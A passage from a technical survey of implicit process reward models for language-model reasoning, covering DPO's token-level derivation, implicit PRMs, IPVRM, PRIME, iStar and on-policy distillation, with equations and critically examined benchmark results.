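The idea that such ratios assign credit to single tokens is older than the implicit PRM and comes from work on direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on pairs of responses, a preferred one $y^w$ and a rejected one $y^l$. It uses the same log ratio as its reward $r$ and widens the gap between the two rewards by minimizing $-\log\sigma(r(y^{w}) - r(y^{l}))$. The original derivation of DPO treats a whole response as one action.

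Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, redid the derivation token by token. They considered the policy $\pi^*$ that earns the most reward after paying a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for departing from the reference model. For this policy,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best achievable reward from prefix $s$, net of the penalty. If the only reward comes at the end, $r(s_t,a_t)$ is zero at every earlier token, and the log ratio is exactly the change in $V^*$. The equation has the form of an advantage, but it measures progress for the best penalized policy, whereas the advantage in policy training measures it for the current one.

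The trained model in the tree is such an optimum, with a reward of $\beta \ln 4$ for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The optimal policy multiplies each right solution's reference probability by 4, then divides all the probabilities by 2.5 so that they sum to 1. This gives the probabilities in the table. Rafailov and colleagues also found that a simple beam search using a DPO model's probabilities gave better responses than ordinary sampling from the model. Yuan and colleagues added the finding that the link between prefixes and completions doesn't depend on DPO or on pairs of responses, so a critic can learn from single solutions labeled right or wrong.

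### What the identity leaves open

The proof doesn't depend on training or correct answers, so the identity holds for any two language models. Rafailov and colleagues similarly conclude that every language model is optimal for some token-level reward, though that reward may be erratic. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) applies this to two base models, Llama and Gemma, treating their log ratio as a reward. The raw scores favoured junk tokens that neither model would write. At $\beta = 1$, a token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million scores 6.9, while one that rises from 0.1 to 0.9 scores only 2.2. The paper therefore multiplies each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. Sampled solutions seldom contain such junk tokens, but the problem matters for any method that also scores tokens the policy did not choose.

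The average is also an average of the model's own scores, so the identity holds even when those scores are wrong. If training leaves a high score on wrong solutions written in a confident style, the prefixes that lead to them also score highly.

A log ratio can measure real success under stricter conditions, which *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) sets out. Suppose one model gives the next-token probabilities $P_1$ found among solutions that succeed, and the other gives the probabilities $P_0$ found among solutions that fail. Bayes' rule then yields, for a token $v$ after prefix $s$,

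$$\log\frac{P_1(v \mid s)}{P_0(v \mid s)} = \operatorname{logit} P(\text{success} \mid s,v) - \operatorname{logit} P(\text{success} \mid s)$$

where $\operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds. In the tree, A begins 80% of the right solutions and 20% of the wrong ones. The log ratio is $\ln 4 = 1.39$, which equals the shift in log-odds as the chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.8. An implicit PRM doesn't meet these conditions. Its reference model imitates all solutions, including the successful ones, and cross-entropy training does not make the other model match the distribution of successes.

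The critic's scores can also become outdated, because the completions come from the reference model and the policy moves away from that model during training. If the policy learns to recover from B and succeeds 80% of the time after it, the critic still gives B a score of −0.45 until it is retrained. A method called PRIME retrains the critic throughout reinforcement learning.

Most seriously for credit assignment, the training data do not determine the step scores. If training fixed the score of every possible solution, the identity would fix every prefix score too, but a dataset contains only a few of the vast number of possible solutions to each problem.

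Suppose the dataset contains only "A, then right" and "B, then wrong", and training gives them the ratios in the table. Their probabilities are then 0.64 and 0.16, and the remaining 0.20 can be split in any proportion between the two unseen solutions. If all of it goes to "B, then right", prefix A has a ratio of 1.28 and the second step of "A, then right" scores +0.22. If all of it goes to "A, then wrong", prefix A has a ratio of 1.68 and that step scores −0.05. The loss is identical in both cases, so the split depends on how the network generalizes.

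### The choice of β and of the loss

For two given models, $\beta$ only scales the scores, so doubling it doubles every score and leaves every ranking unchanged. During training, $\beta$ also determines how far the trained model must move from the reference model before the loss flattens out. To bring $\sigma(r)$ to 0.95, a solution's log ratio must reach about 2.9 with $\beta = 1$ and about 59 with $\beta = 0.05$, the value Yuan and colleagues chose by experiment.

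Yuan and colleagues also made a theoretical argument for their scores. If the scores of complete solutions stay fixed, the prefix score approaches their plain average as $\beta$ grows and their maximum as $\beta$ approaches zero. The average corresponds to soft labels from sampled continuations, and the maximum to hard labels. Soft labels can be too low on difficult problems and hard labels too high, so they suggested that a value in between could be more accurate.

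This is more hoped for than proven, because the intermediate values are again averages of the model's own scores. With $\beta = 0.05$, the prefix score can also be very close to the maximum. If right solutions score one point more than wrong ones, the lost minus sign in the running example lowers the prefix score by only $0.05 \times \ln 7 \approx 0.10$, even though it cuts the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.1.

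$\sigma(r)$ also cannot be read as the probability that a solution is correct. For the empty prefix, the identity gives a score of zero on every problem, so the ratios must average 1 over solutions sampled from the reference model. At $\beta = 0.05$, a value of $\sigma(r)$ above 0.6 requires a ratio of about 3,300. At most about one in 3,300 of the reference model's solutions to a problem can reach that level, even if nine in ten are correct. A few memorized training solutions can all exceed it, because each has only a tiny share of the total probability. The scores can still rank solutions to the same problem.

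Length can distort that ranking. *LaSeR* (2025) examined 32 solutions that the reasoning model Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B wrote for one AIME problem, scoring them against the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The cumulative log ratio rose with the number of tokens in every solution, and longer solutions tended to finish with higher scores. Some upward drift is unavoidable when the numerator model wrote the text, because the expected log ratio is then a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, which is never negative. The expected drift is downward over text from the reference model. Because incorrect solutions are generally longer than correct ones, *LaSeR* concludes that the score doesn't reliably show which solution is better.

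Yuan and colleagues tried cross-entropy and three other losses. DPO and NCA, a contrastive loss, compare a right and a wrong solution to the same problem. Cross-entropy and KTO, a loss based on prospect theory, train on individual solutions, so they can use problems whose sampled solutions are all right or all wrong. Cross-entropy improved all the generating models even with a single solution per problem, whereas DPO needed more data to become useful.

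### The results of 2024

Yuan and colleagues trained their critics from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. For comparison, they trained a PRM on the same solutions with sampled step labels, following *Math-Shepherd*. They tested the critics by best-of-N selection on 500 MATH problems, using solutions from three language models and scoring each solution by its lowest step score. The table gives accuracy in percent.

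| Critic | Mistral-7B, best of 64 | Llama-3.1-8B, best of 64 | Llama-3.1-70B, best of 64 | Average over N = 4, 16 and 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one solution) | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 | – |
| PRM with sampled step labels | 26.8 | 52.8 | 68.8 | 47.8 |
| Implicit PRM, DPO | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 | 50.4 |
| Implicit PRM, NCA | 28.0 | 55.2 | 71.6 | 49.4 |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 53.0 | 67.2 | 48.4 |
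| Implicit PRM, KTO | 18.6 | 50.8 | 67.2 | 45.7 |

The PRM with sampled labels took 38.8 times as much compute for data collection and training as the cross-entropy version. Yuan and colleagues also state that their method outperformed the PRM with sampled labels using less than 1/38 of the training data. The reduction is plausible, since an implicit PRM needs no continuations from intermediate steps. The gain in accuracy is less certain, because the cross-entropy version led by 0.6 points overall and was level at N = 64. The DPO version had a clearer lead of 2.6 points, but the 38.8-fold figure is for the cross-entropy version.

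Much of the benefit appeared without further training. When Yuan and colleagues ranked solutions by the log-probabilities of the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy averaged 45.8%, compared with 39.1% for single solutions. This 6.7-point gain is more than half of the improvement that the best implicit PRM achieved.

Dropping the reference model when scoring solutions did not hurt accuracy either. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the reference model already gave high probability to good steps, so dividing by its probabilities removed useful information. They justify dropping it by treating it as uniform over tokens. A uniform reference adds the same constant for every token, so its effect cancels only between texts of equal length. Keeping the reference model raised the total time for generating and scoring by about half when Mistral-7B generated the solutions, and by a tenth when the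 70-billion-parameter Llama did.

A second round of training on *Math-Shepherd* step labels changed the average by less than half a point. Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because theirs were noisy and their method of adding them may have been poor. As in the Qwen comparison, best-of-N selection may also have hidden some of the benefit.

Good critics were often poor at solving problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 45.2% of the MATH problems before this training. DPO produced the best critic, but that model solved only 25.8%. KTO produced the worst critic, which was the only one to solve more problems than the original model.

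### Reliance on surface tokens

Other studies had found that implicit reward models rank responses less accurately than explicit ones, especially on unfamiliar data. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by training both kinds from the same language models, with the same preference pairs and loss. The explicit model computes its reward by applying a linear function to the hidden representation, the vector that encodes the response inside the network. The implicit model uses the log ratio instead.

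They worked out how one training update on a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ changes the reward of some other response $\bar y$. With the hidden representations $h$ held fixed, the change for an explicit model is proportional to

$$\big\langle h_{\bar y},\; h_{y^+} - h_{y^-} \big\rangle$$

The reward of $\bar y$ rises if its representation is more closely aligned with that of the preferred response than with that of the rejected one. Wording matters only through the representations, which tend to encode meaning. For an implicit model, the change in reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from $\bar y$ and one from a training response. A pair's coefficient is positive when the tokens are identical but can be negative when they differ. At a single position, raising the probability of one word takes probability from its alternatives, including synonyms, so training on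 a good response can lower the reward of a paraphrase.

Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four agreeing responses, marked as preferred, and four disagreeing ones, marked as rejected. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still had an accuracy of 1, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 0.02, far worse than guessing, because training had pushed the rewards for the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

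Larger tests used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The accuracies below are averages, and chance is 0.5.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat responses | Same kind | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| Chat responses | Paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| Chat responses | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Same kind | 0.971 | 0.972 |
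| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Another mathematics set | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

The fifth row is the most relevant to reasoning. When the mathematics solutions came from a different source, the implicit models fell almost to the level of guessing, while the explicit models did no worse than before. But this weakness is specific to changes of wording, since the implicit models did as well as the explicit ones or better when the subject changed.

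Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to check answers without learning to solve problems. Their result counts against a rival explanation, that the model might have to learn both because it is also a generator. Raising the score of a correct answer means raising its probability, and solving a problem is often harder than checking an answer. They show that the model can score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one while its total probability of answering correctly grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If that probability starts out negligible, it can stay negligible.

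To test this, they used Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that visit every vertex of a graph exactly once. Such cycles are hard to find but easy to check. Implicit models distinguished valid cycles from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new graphs, compared with 98.0% for explicit models, but did not generate a single valid cycle. The MATH scores of Yuan and colleagues' critics fit this result, since the best critic had lost much of its ability to solve problems.

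It is less clear how far the finding applies to step scores. Razin and colleagues trained on preference pairs, scored only complete responses, and left rewards for intermediate steps to later work. But a sound derivation can be worded in many ways, so a critic whose scores depend on wording would probably misjudge its steps.

### Training the prefixes directly

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to a mismatch between training and use. Training constrains only the sum of the token scores over a complete solution, but developers then use the scores of its parts. Many ways of dividing the sum fit the labels equally well, as in the tree with two unseen solutions, and the network may learn one that follows formatting or other features that happen to correlate with correct answers.

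Their remedy, the implicit prefix-value reward model (IPVRM), keeps the log ratio but trains it at every token. The score of a prefix is now an average per token,

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

and the loss for a solution of $T$ tokens compares each of these scores with the final-answer label $l$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\,l\,\log\sigma(\bar v_t - m) + (1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(\bar v_t + m)\big)\Big]$$

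Training with the margin $m$ pushes the scores of prefixes from correct solutions above $m$ and those from wrong solutions below $-m$. Dividing by $t$ compensates for the sum growing with length. Gao and colleagues used $\beta = 10$ and $m = 5$, so a prefix from a correct solution needs an average log ratio of 0.5 per token to reach the margin.

As in FreePRM, every prefix of a solution gets the same label, and the target is the prefix's value. Gao and colleagues accept these noisy labels to get a training signal at every token. Prefix values can fall and rise again, whereas Jia and colleagues assume that once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix that continues it is also faulty.

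The scores are still not probabilities, because the ratios at any given length must also average 1 over the reference model's prefixes. With $\beta = 10$, a 100-token prefix needs a ratio of about 57 to reach $\sigma(\bar v_t) = 0.6$, so at most one in 57 of the reference model's 100-token prefixes can score that high on any problem. Gao and colleagues describe the output as a score that separates good prefixes from bad ones but is not strictly calibrated.

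The experiments compared IPVRM with the original implicit PRM and with Q-RM, an explicit reward model that scores tokens. The best-of-N figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over two mathematics benchmarks and over N = 4, 16 and 64.

| Starting model | ProcessBench F1: implicit PRM | ProcessBench F1: IPVRM | ProcessBench F1: Q-RM | Best-of-N: implicit PRM | Best-of-N: IPVRM | Best-of-N: Q-RM |
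|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 25.1 | 28.1 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 46.8 | 47.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 27.3 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 37.7 | 20.3 | 20.7 | 19.7 |

IPVRM was better than the implicit PRM at finding faulty steps with all four starting models, but the gain shrank from 13.7 points on the smallest Qwen model to 3.4 on the largest. In best-of-N selection, the two were level on Qwen3-8B. Q-RM came within a point of IPVRM on ProcessBench in three of the four cases, so the new training mostly brought the implicit model up to the level of an explicit one.

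The difference between the two tests supports Gao and colleagues' diagnosis. The best-of-N solutions came from the same policy as the training data and shared its format of tagged actions such as "assess" and "verify", while ProcessBench solutions have a different format. The original implicit PRM could rank complete solutions in the familiar format but was much worse at finding errors in the unfamiliar one. Reliance on surface tokens would produce the same pattern, so the two explanations are hard to separate here. The log ratio cannot be the whole problem, since IPVRM uses it too.

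IPVRM differs from the implicit PRM in its prefix labels, length normalization and margin, and its $\beta$ is 200 times larger. The margin explains only about two points of the gain, since the 0.6-billion-parameter model still scored 37.0 on ProcessBench without it. It is unclear how much of the rest comes from training on prefixes.

The scoring rule also affects the results. The ProcessBench figures in the table use only the log ratios of tokens within the current step. When whole prefixes were scored instead, IPVRM reached 32.1 on Qwen3-0.6B and the implicit PRM reached 23.8. IPVRM still leads, but it does better with the step-only rule, even though scoring whole prefixes is closer to what it learns in training.

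Gao and colleagues also varied the weight of early and late prefixes in the loss. On Qwen3-0.6B, more weight on late prefixes raised best-of-N accuracy on MATH from 45.2% to 46.5% but lowered the ProcessBench score from 39.1 to 37.2. More weight on early prefixes lowered accuracy to 43.1% and raised the ProcessBench score to 40.1. A critic that chooses among finished solutions may therefore need different training from one that locates errors.

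Even with direct training on prefixes, differences between neighbouring scores contain little information about the outcome. Gao and colleagues cut solutions to MATH problems at random points and took the five most probable next tokens at each. The policy then finished the solution once from each token, giving 2,500 continuations. The prefix score predicted success to some extent, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. The change in score from adding one token had a correlation of only 0.02 with success. A weak correlation is expected, because one token rarely decides a long solution and one continuation is a noisy measure of its effect. Gao and colleagues therefore treat the change as a local training signal and do not claim that it estimates the long-run return.

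## Using implicit rewards during reinforcement learning

An implicit PRM learns from final answers, and reinforcement learning produces new ones at every training step. Developers can therefore keep retraining the PRM as the policy changes, without collecting more labels. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a training method called PRIME on this idea in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*.

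### The PRIME procedure

PRIME starts from a language model that has already had supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. Copies of this model serve as the policy, the implicit PRM and the reference model. Because the PRM and the reference model are identical at first, every token's log ratio is zero and the first update depends only on the verifier.

1. The policy writes four solutions to each problem in a batch of 256.
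2. The verifier scores every solution, with 1 or 0 in mathematics and with the share of unit tests passed in programming.
3. A filter discards problems that the policy solves too often or too seldom.
4. The PRM and the reference model read the remaining solutions, and their log ratio gives each token a reward.
5. A cross-entropy update trains the PRM on the same solutions and their outcomes.
6. The algorithm combines the token rewards with the verifier's rewards and updates the policy with PPO's clipped loss.

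The token rewards come from the PRM as it was before its update in step 5. Scoring the solutions again after the update made the PRM more accurate, but the policy earned about the same reward from the verifier.

For token $t$ of solution $i$, out of $K$ solutions to the same problem, the advantage is the sum of two returns:

$$A_t^i = \sum_{s=t}^{T_i}\gamma^{s-t}\Big[r_\phi(y_s^i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\bar r_\phi(y^j)\Big] + \Big[r_o(y^i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_o(y^j)\Big]$$

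Here $r_\phi(y_s^i)$ is the implicit reward of one token, $\bar r_\phi(y^j)$ is the average token reward in solution $j$, $r_o$ is the verifier's reward and $T_i$ is the solution's length. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes distant rewards count less when it is below 1. The second bracket is ordinary RLOO. (The printed formula has no bar over the baseline's $r_\phi$, but the text describes an average.)

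The formula subtracts the verifier's baseline once but subtracts the PRM's baseline again for every remaining token. Each extra token therefore lowers the policy's reward when the PRM rates the other solutions highly and raises it when the PRM rates them poorly. This length incentive follows from the formula, but no experiment has isolated it.

Cui and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues had chosen for ranking solutions. They used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for the policy and twice that for the PRM, with no penalty for moving away from the starting checkpoint.

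### The gain over outcome rewards

The main experiment compared PRIME with RLOO, which used only the verifier's reward. Both runs started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on 230,000 solutions. The table gives accuracy in percent after 240 training steps.

| Benchmark | Outcome reward only | PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| AMC | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| MATH-500 | 73.2 | 78.2 |
| Minerva Math | 36.4 | 39.3 |
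| OlympiadBench | 35.4 | 40.3 |
| LeetCode | 28.3 | 31.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.7 | 27.5 |
| Reported average | 36.9 | 41.0 |

PRIME's reported average is 4.1 points higher than the reported outcome-only average. However, the seven outcome-only scores average 38.1, so either the reported average or one of the scores must be wrong. If the individual scores are right, PRIME's lead is 2.9 points.

PRIME also needed only 40% of the training steps to earn the same verifier reward as the outcome-only run, which Cui and colleagues describe as a 2.5-fold gain in sample efficiency. The abstract's larger figure, an improvement of 15.1 points, compares the policy after 592 steps with the starting checkpoint, so it includes any gain the verifier's reward would have produced alone.

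A PRIME step took 680 seconds, 28% longer than the 531 seconds for outcome rewards alone (the paper's text gives 24%). Updating the PRM accounts for nearly all of the difference. Because PRIME needed 2.5 times fewer steps, it was still about twice as fast overall. In a separate run on a model that writes much longer solutions, PRIME added only about 18% to the time per step, because generation took up more of each step.

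PRIME kept its lead beyond the first 240 steps and was 3.7% ahead after 800. With 16 solutions per problem instead of four, it led by about 4.4%. Implicit rewards also helped with other ways of estimating the advantage, raising the average from 36.0 to 37.8 with REINFORCE, from 36.1 to 37.8 with GRPO and from 35.8 to 39.4 with PPO. The size of the PRM made little difference. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PRMs of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters led to averages of 32.0, 32.6 and 31.8.

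PRIME also takes much less time than estimating values by sampling extra continuations during training, as Kazemnejad and colleagues do in VinePPO. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model on MATH, 96 steps took 1.2 hours with PRIME and 13.9 hours with VinePPO, and the final accuracies were 18.8% and 18.4%.

### The same model as reward and as baseline

An implicit PRM can also serve as a baseline, in place of the value model in PPO. Cui and colleagues compared the two uses in plain REINFORCE with $\gamma = 1$. Let $v_\phi(y_{<t})$ be the prefix score before token $t$, which is the sum of the token rewards so far. The two advantages are

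$$A_t^{\text{reward}} = r_o(y) + \sum_{s=t}^{T} r_\phi(y_s), \qquad A_t^{\text{value}} = r_o(y) - v_\phi(y_{<t})$$

The version that used the PRM as a reward model averaged 37.8% on the seven benchmarks, and the version that used it as a value model averaged 36.6%. REINFORCE scored 36.0% without a critic and 35.8% with a conventional value model. Cui and colleagues conclude that PRMs work better as reward models than as value models.

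Their formulas point to a different reading of this result. Each token reward is the difference between two neighbouring prefix scores, so the sum telescopes to $v_\phi(y) - v_\phi(y_{<t})$, where $v_\phi(y)$ is the PRM's score for the whole solution. It follows that

$$A_t^{\text{reward}} = A_t^{\text{value}} + v_\phi(y)$$

This equation follows from the paper's formulas, but the paper does not report it. The extra term is the same for every token in a solution. For example, suppose a PRM gives the following made-up scores to the failed solution with the lost minus sign.

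| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 (the mistake) | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix score before the step | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Prefix score after the step | 0.2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| Step reward | +0.2 | +0.3 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Credit with the PRM as baseline | 0 | −0.2 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Credit with the PRM as reward | −2.0 | −2.2 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

The last two rows differ by exactly −2.0 in every column. The differences in credit between steps are therefore the same in both versions, so finer credit cannot by itself explain why one led to a better policy. The reward version also adds a term that scores the whole solution a second time, much as an outcome reward model would. Because of this term, the method is not quite potential-based shaping, to which Cui and colleagues compare it, since such shaping adds rewards without changing the best policy. Giving every token $r_o(y) + v_\phi(y)$,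 with no prefix scores, would show how much of the gain comes from the extra term.

The baseline in the value version is also on the wrong scale. It should predict the return, which here lies between 0 and 1, but $v_\phi$ is a log ratio that training pushes well above zero for correct solutions and well below zero for wrong ones. In the table, this gives the last step of a failed solution a credit of +1.5. The mismatch adds no bias, but it can add a lot of noise. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how an implicit PRM would perform as a baseline if its output were converted to a probability of success.

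The value version solved five of the 30 AIME problems and the reward version solved two, but the reward version led by about three points on the other six benchmarks. PPO, which uses a value model, scored 39.4% with implicit rewards, compared with 37.8% for REINFORCE with the same rewards. The results therefore do not show that implicit rewards make a conventional value model redundant, which is what Cui and colleagues argue.

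### Updating the critic during training

To test whether the critic needs to change along with the policy, Cui and colleagues first trained a PRM on 500,000 extra examples generated by Llama and Qwen models. They froze it in one run and kept updating it in another. During both runs, they paired correct and wrong solutions from the current policy and counted how often the PRM scored the correct one higher.

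The frozen PRM started out accurate but became steadily less so, while the updated PRM improved, as did the policy trained with it. A third PRM, which began as an unmodified copy of the starting checkpoint, produced the best policy. Cui and colleagues suspect that it did better because it was trained only on the policy's own solutions. Their accuracy measure covers only complete solutions, so it shows that an updated PRM still judges outcomes accurately, but not whether it still locates mistakes.

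Updating a critic during reinforcement learning can also make it less accurate. Gao and colleagues continued to train IPVRM, their prefix-trained critic, during reinforcement learning on Llama-3.2-1B. With simple updates, its accuracy soon fell towards chance, and the policy ended up worse than with a frozen critic. They attribute this to an imbalance in the labels. If the policy solves a problem three times out of four, the critic is trained on three correct solutions for every wrong one and can lower its loss by giving all solutions high scores.

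They corrected this in two ways. The first gives each correct solution a weight of $1-\mu$ in the loss and each wrong one a weight of $\mu$, where $\mu$ is the share of correct solutions to the problem. In the case above, the three correct solutions weigh 0.25 each and the wrong one 0.75, so correct and wrong solutions have equal total weight. The second adds $\operatorname{logit}\mu$ to the critic's score inside the loss, so the critic has to learn only how a solution differs from what the problem's difficulty would predict. Either correction stabilised training, and the two together worked best.

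PRIME's filter removes the most lopsided problems, but filtering may not be enough. Gao and colleagues also chose training problems that had both correct and wrong solutions, and they still needed the corrections.

### A replication and a prefix-trained critic

Gao and colleagues also ran PRIME itself on two Qwen and two Llama models, using its published training data and code. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks, with eight sampled solutions per problem.

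| Training method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 11.6 | 28.7 | 3.6 | 9.3 |
| GRPO with outcome reward | 14.5 | 33.5 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| PRIME | 15.2 | 34.4 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| GRPO with IPVRM | 16.3 | 36.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| DistRL with IPVRM | 16.7 | 37.7 | 4.8 | 10.3 |

In the replication, PRIME beat outcome rewards by less than a point on the Qwen models and lost to them by a similar margin on the Llama models. On Llama-3.2-3B, it finished slightly below its starting checkpoint. Unlike the original experiments, the replication trained low-rank adapters instead of all the weights and compared PRIME with GRPO instead of RLOO. Each setting was run only once, so differences this small could be due to chance. Still, the results give little reason to expect the original gain of three or four points on a new model.

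How the algorithm uses the critic's scores also matters. Gao and colleagues applied generalized advantage estimation to the original implicit PRM's scores and added the result to GRPO's advantage. With this method, Qwen3-0.6B reached 13.3%, lower than with PRIME, which uses the same kind of critic, or GRPO with no critic.

IPVRM did better than outcome rewards on all four models, although the lead on Llama-3.2-3B was only 0.1 points. The last row adds distribution-level reinforcement learning (DistRL), which also updates tokens that the policy considered but did not write. Because an implicit critic is a language model, a single pass gives its probabilities for every possible next token. DistRL takes all the tokens to which the policy gave a probability of at least 0.1 and assigns each candidate $y'$ the advantage

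$$A(s_t,y') = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y' \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid s_t)}$$

divided by the standard deviation of the prefix scores in the batch. Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the current solutions. The loss weights each candidate by its probability, and the whole candidate term counts for a tenth as much as the ordinary update on sampled tokens. The extra memory is small, at 30.9 gigabytes compared with 30.2 for the smallest model.

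The extra updates affect few tokens beyond those sampled. At the threshold of 0.1, an average position has 1.33 candidates, which together hold 96% of the probability. Since the sampled token is nearly always one of them, at most about 37% of positions have a candidate other than the sampled token. These updates also rely on changes in score between neighbouring tokens, which barely correlated with success in the earlier test of IPVRM. Gao and colleagues therefore keep the weight low and use the sampled tokens for long-range credit.

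DistRL raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.4 points over GRPO with the same critic. According to the abstract, its gains are limited when implicit rewards are unreliable and consistent when the rewards come from IPVRM. But on Qwen3-0.6B, the largest gain came with the original implicit PRM, from 13.3% to 14.7%, while the gain with IPVRM was only 0.4 points.

The corrections for label imbalance and the choice of reference model had at least as much effect as the new critic. Without the corrections, DistRL with IPVRM scored 15.4% on Qwen3-0.6B, so the new critic accounts for 0.7 points of the two-point lead over DistRL with the original critic, and the corrections account for the other 1.3. Using the fixed starting checkpoint as the reference lowered accuracy from 16.7% to 15.2%, the same as PRIME's. Gao and colleagues attribute this drop to a fixed reference reflecting completions that the policy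 no longer writes. Cui and colleagues had tried both references in PRIME and found similar training rewards.

### Agents that act over many turns

An agent that shops on a website or plays a puzzle game acts over many turns, observing the result of each action before choosing the next. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted implicit rewards to such tasks in a method called iStar. In iStar, a step is a whole turn $a_t$, including the agent's written reasoning and its action. The reward for a step is $\beta$ times the log ratio of the turn's probability under the PRM to its probability under the latest policy snapshot.

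The PRM trains with the DPO loss on pairs of trajectories, one better and one worse. A trajectory $\tau$ is the complete record of an attempt at a task, and its score is the sum of its turn rewards. The DPO loss needs only a ranking, so it works on tasks without a verifier. In SOTOPIA, a test environment that simulates conversations in which each speaker has a private goal, a trajectory counts as positive if its score for achieving the goal exceeds 6 out of 10. The choice of loss may matter little where a verifier exists, since PRIME scored 32.4% with the DPO loss and 32.3% with cross-entropy after 96 steps.

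To train the policy, iStar adds two advantages:

$$A(a_t) = A^E(\tau) + \alpha A^S(a_t)$$

The episode advantage $A^E$ compares outcomes across eight trajectories, as in standard GRPO. The step advantage $A^S$ normalises each turn's reward against all the turns in the group. The coefficient $\alpha$ is 1. Unlike PRIME, iStar does not add the rewards of later steps to a turn's credit, so there is no telescoping sum to bring in the PRM's score for the whole trajectory.

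The main tests used 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and in VisualSokoban the agent pushes boxes onto targets. GiGPO, a rival method, compares actions taken in the same state in different trajectories. The table gives success rates in percent over three random seeds.

| Method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO with outcome reward | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
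| PRIME | 81.5 ± 1.8 | – |
| GiGPO | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 85.9 ± 2.6 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |

The improvement over outcome rewards is clear in both environments, but on WebShop the lead over GiGPO is smaller than the spread between seeds. Liu and colleagues left PRIME out of the VisualSokoban comparison because they said it needs binary outcomes. That requirement seems too strict, since PRIME's own programming reward was the fraction of tests passed.

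On SOTOPIA, the paper claims improvements of up to 14% and 48% in hard scenarios, but these are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale. When Llama-3.1-8B talked to itself, its score rose from 7.92 to 8.06. This gain of about 2% is hardly more than the variation between seeds. Its score rose by about 7%, from 6.68 to 7.16, when it talked to GPT-4o.

Liu and colleagues argue that token rewards are too noisy for long episodes and that rewarding whole turns works better. In a test with one seed, token rewards gave 82.0% success on WebShop and turn rewards gave 89.1%. Part of that gap may be luck, since iStar, which uses turn rewards, averaged 86.5% over three seeds. In VisualSokoban, the learned rewards also beat the game's own step rewards, 93.0% to 87.5%. The game awards a point for each box on a target and subtracts a little for every move, but it has no extra penalty for pushing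 a box into a corner where the agent can't retrieve it. A critic trained on outcomes can learn to score such moves lower.

### A teacher's log ratio as the reward

On-policy distillation uses almost the same formula without training a critic. A student model writes solutions, and a teacher model, usually a stronger one, scores every token. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) credits the method to Agarwal and colleagues (2024) and its policy-gradient form to Lu and Thinking Machines Lab (2025). In that form a token's advantage is

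$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. The token becomes more probable if the teacher rates it higher than the student does. No verifier is involved, and the average reward reaches its maximum of zero when the two models agree, so this reward alone gives the student no reason to surpass its teacher.

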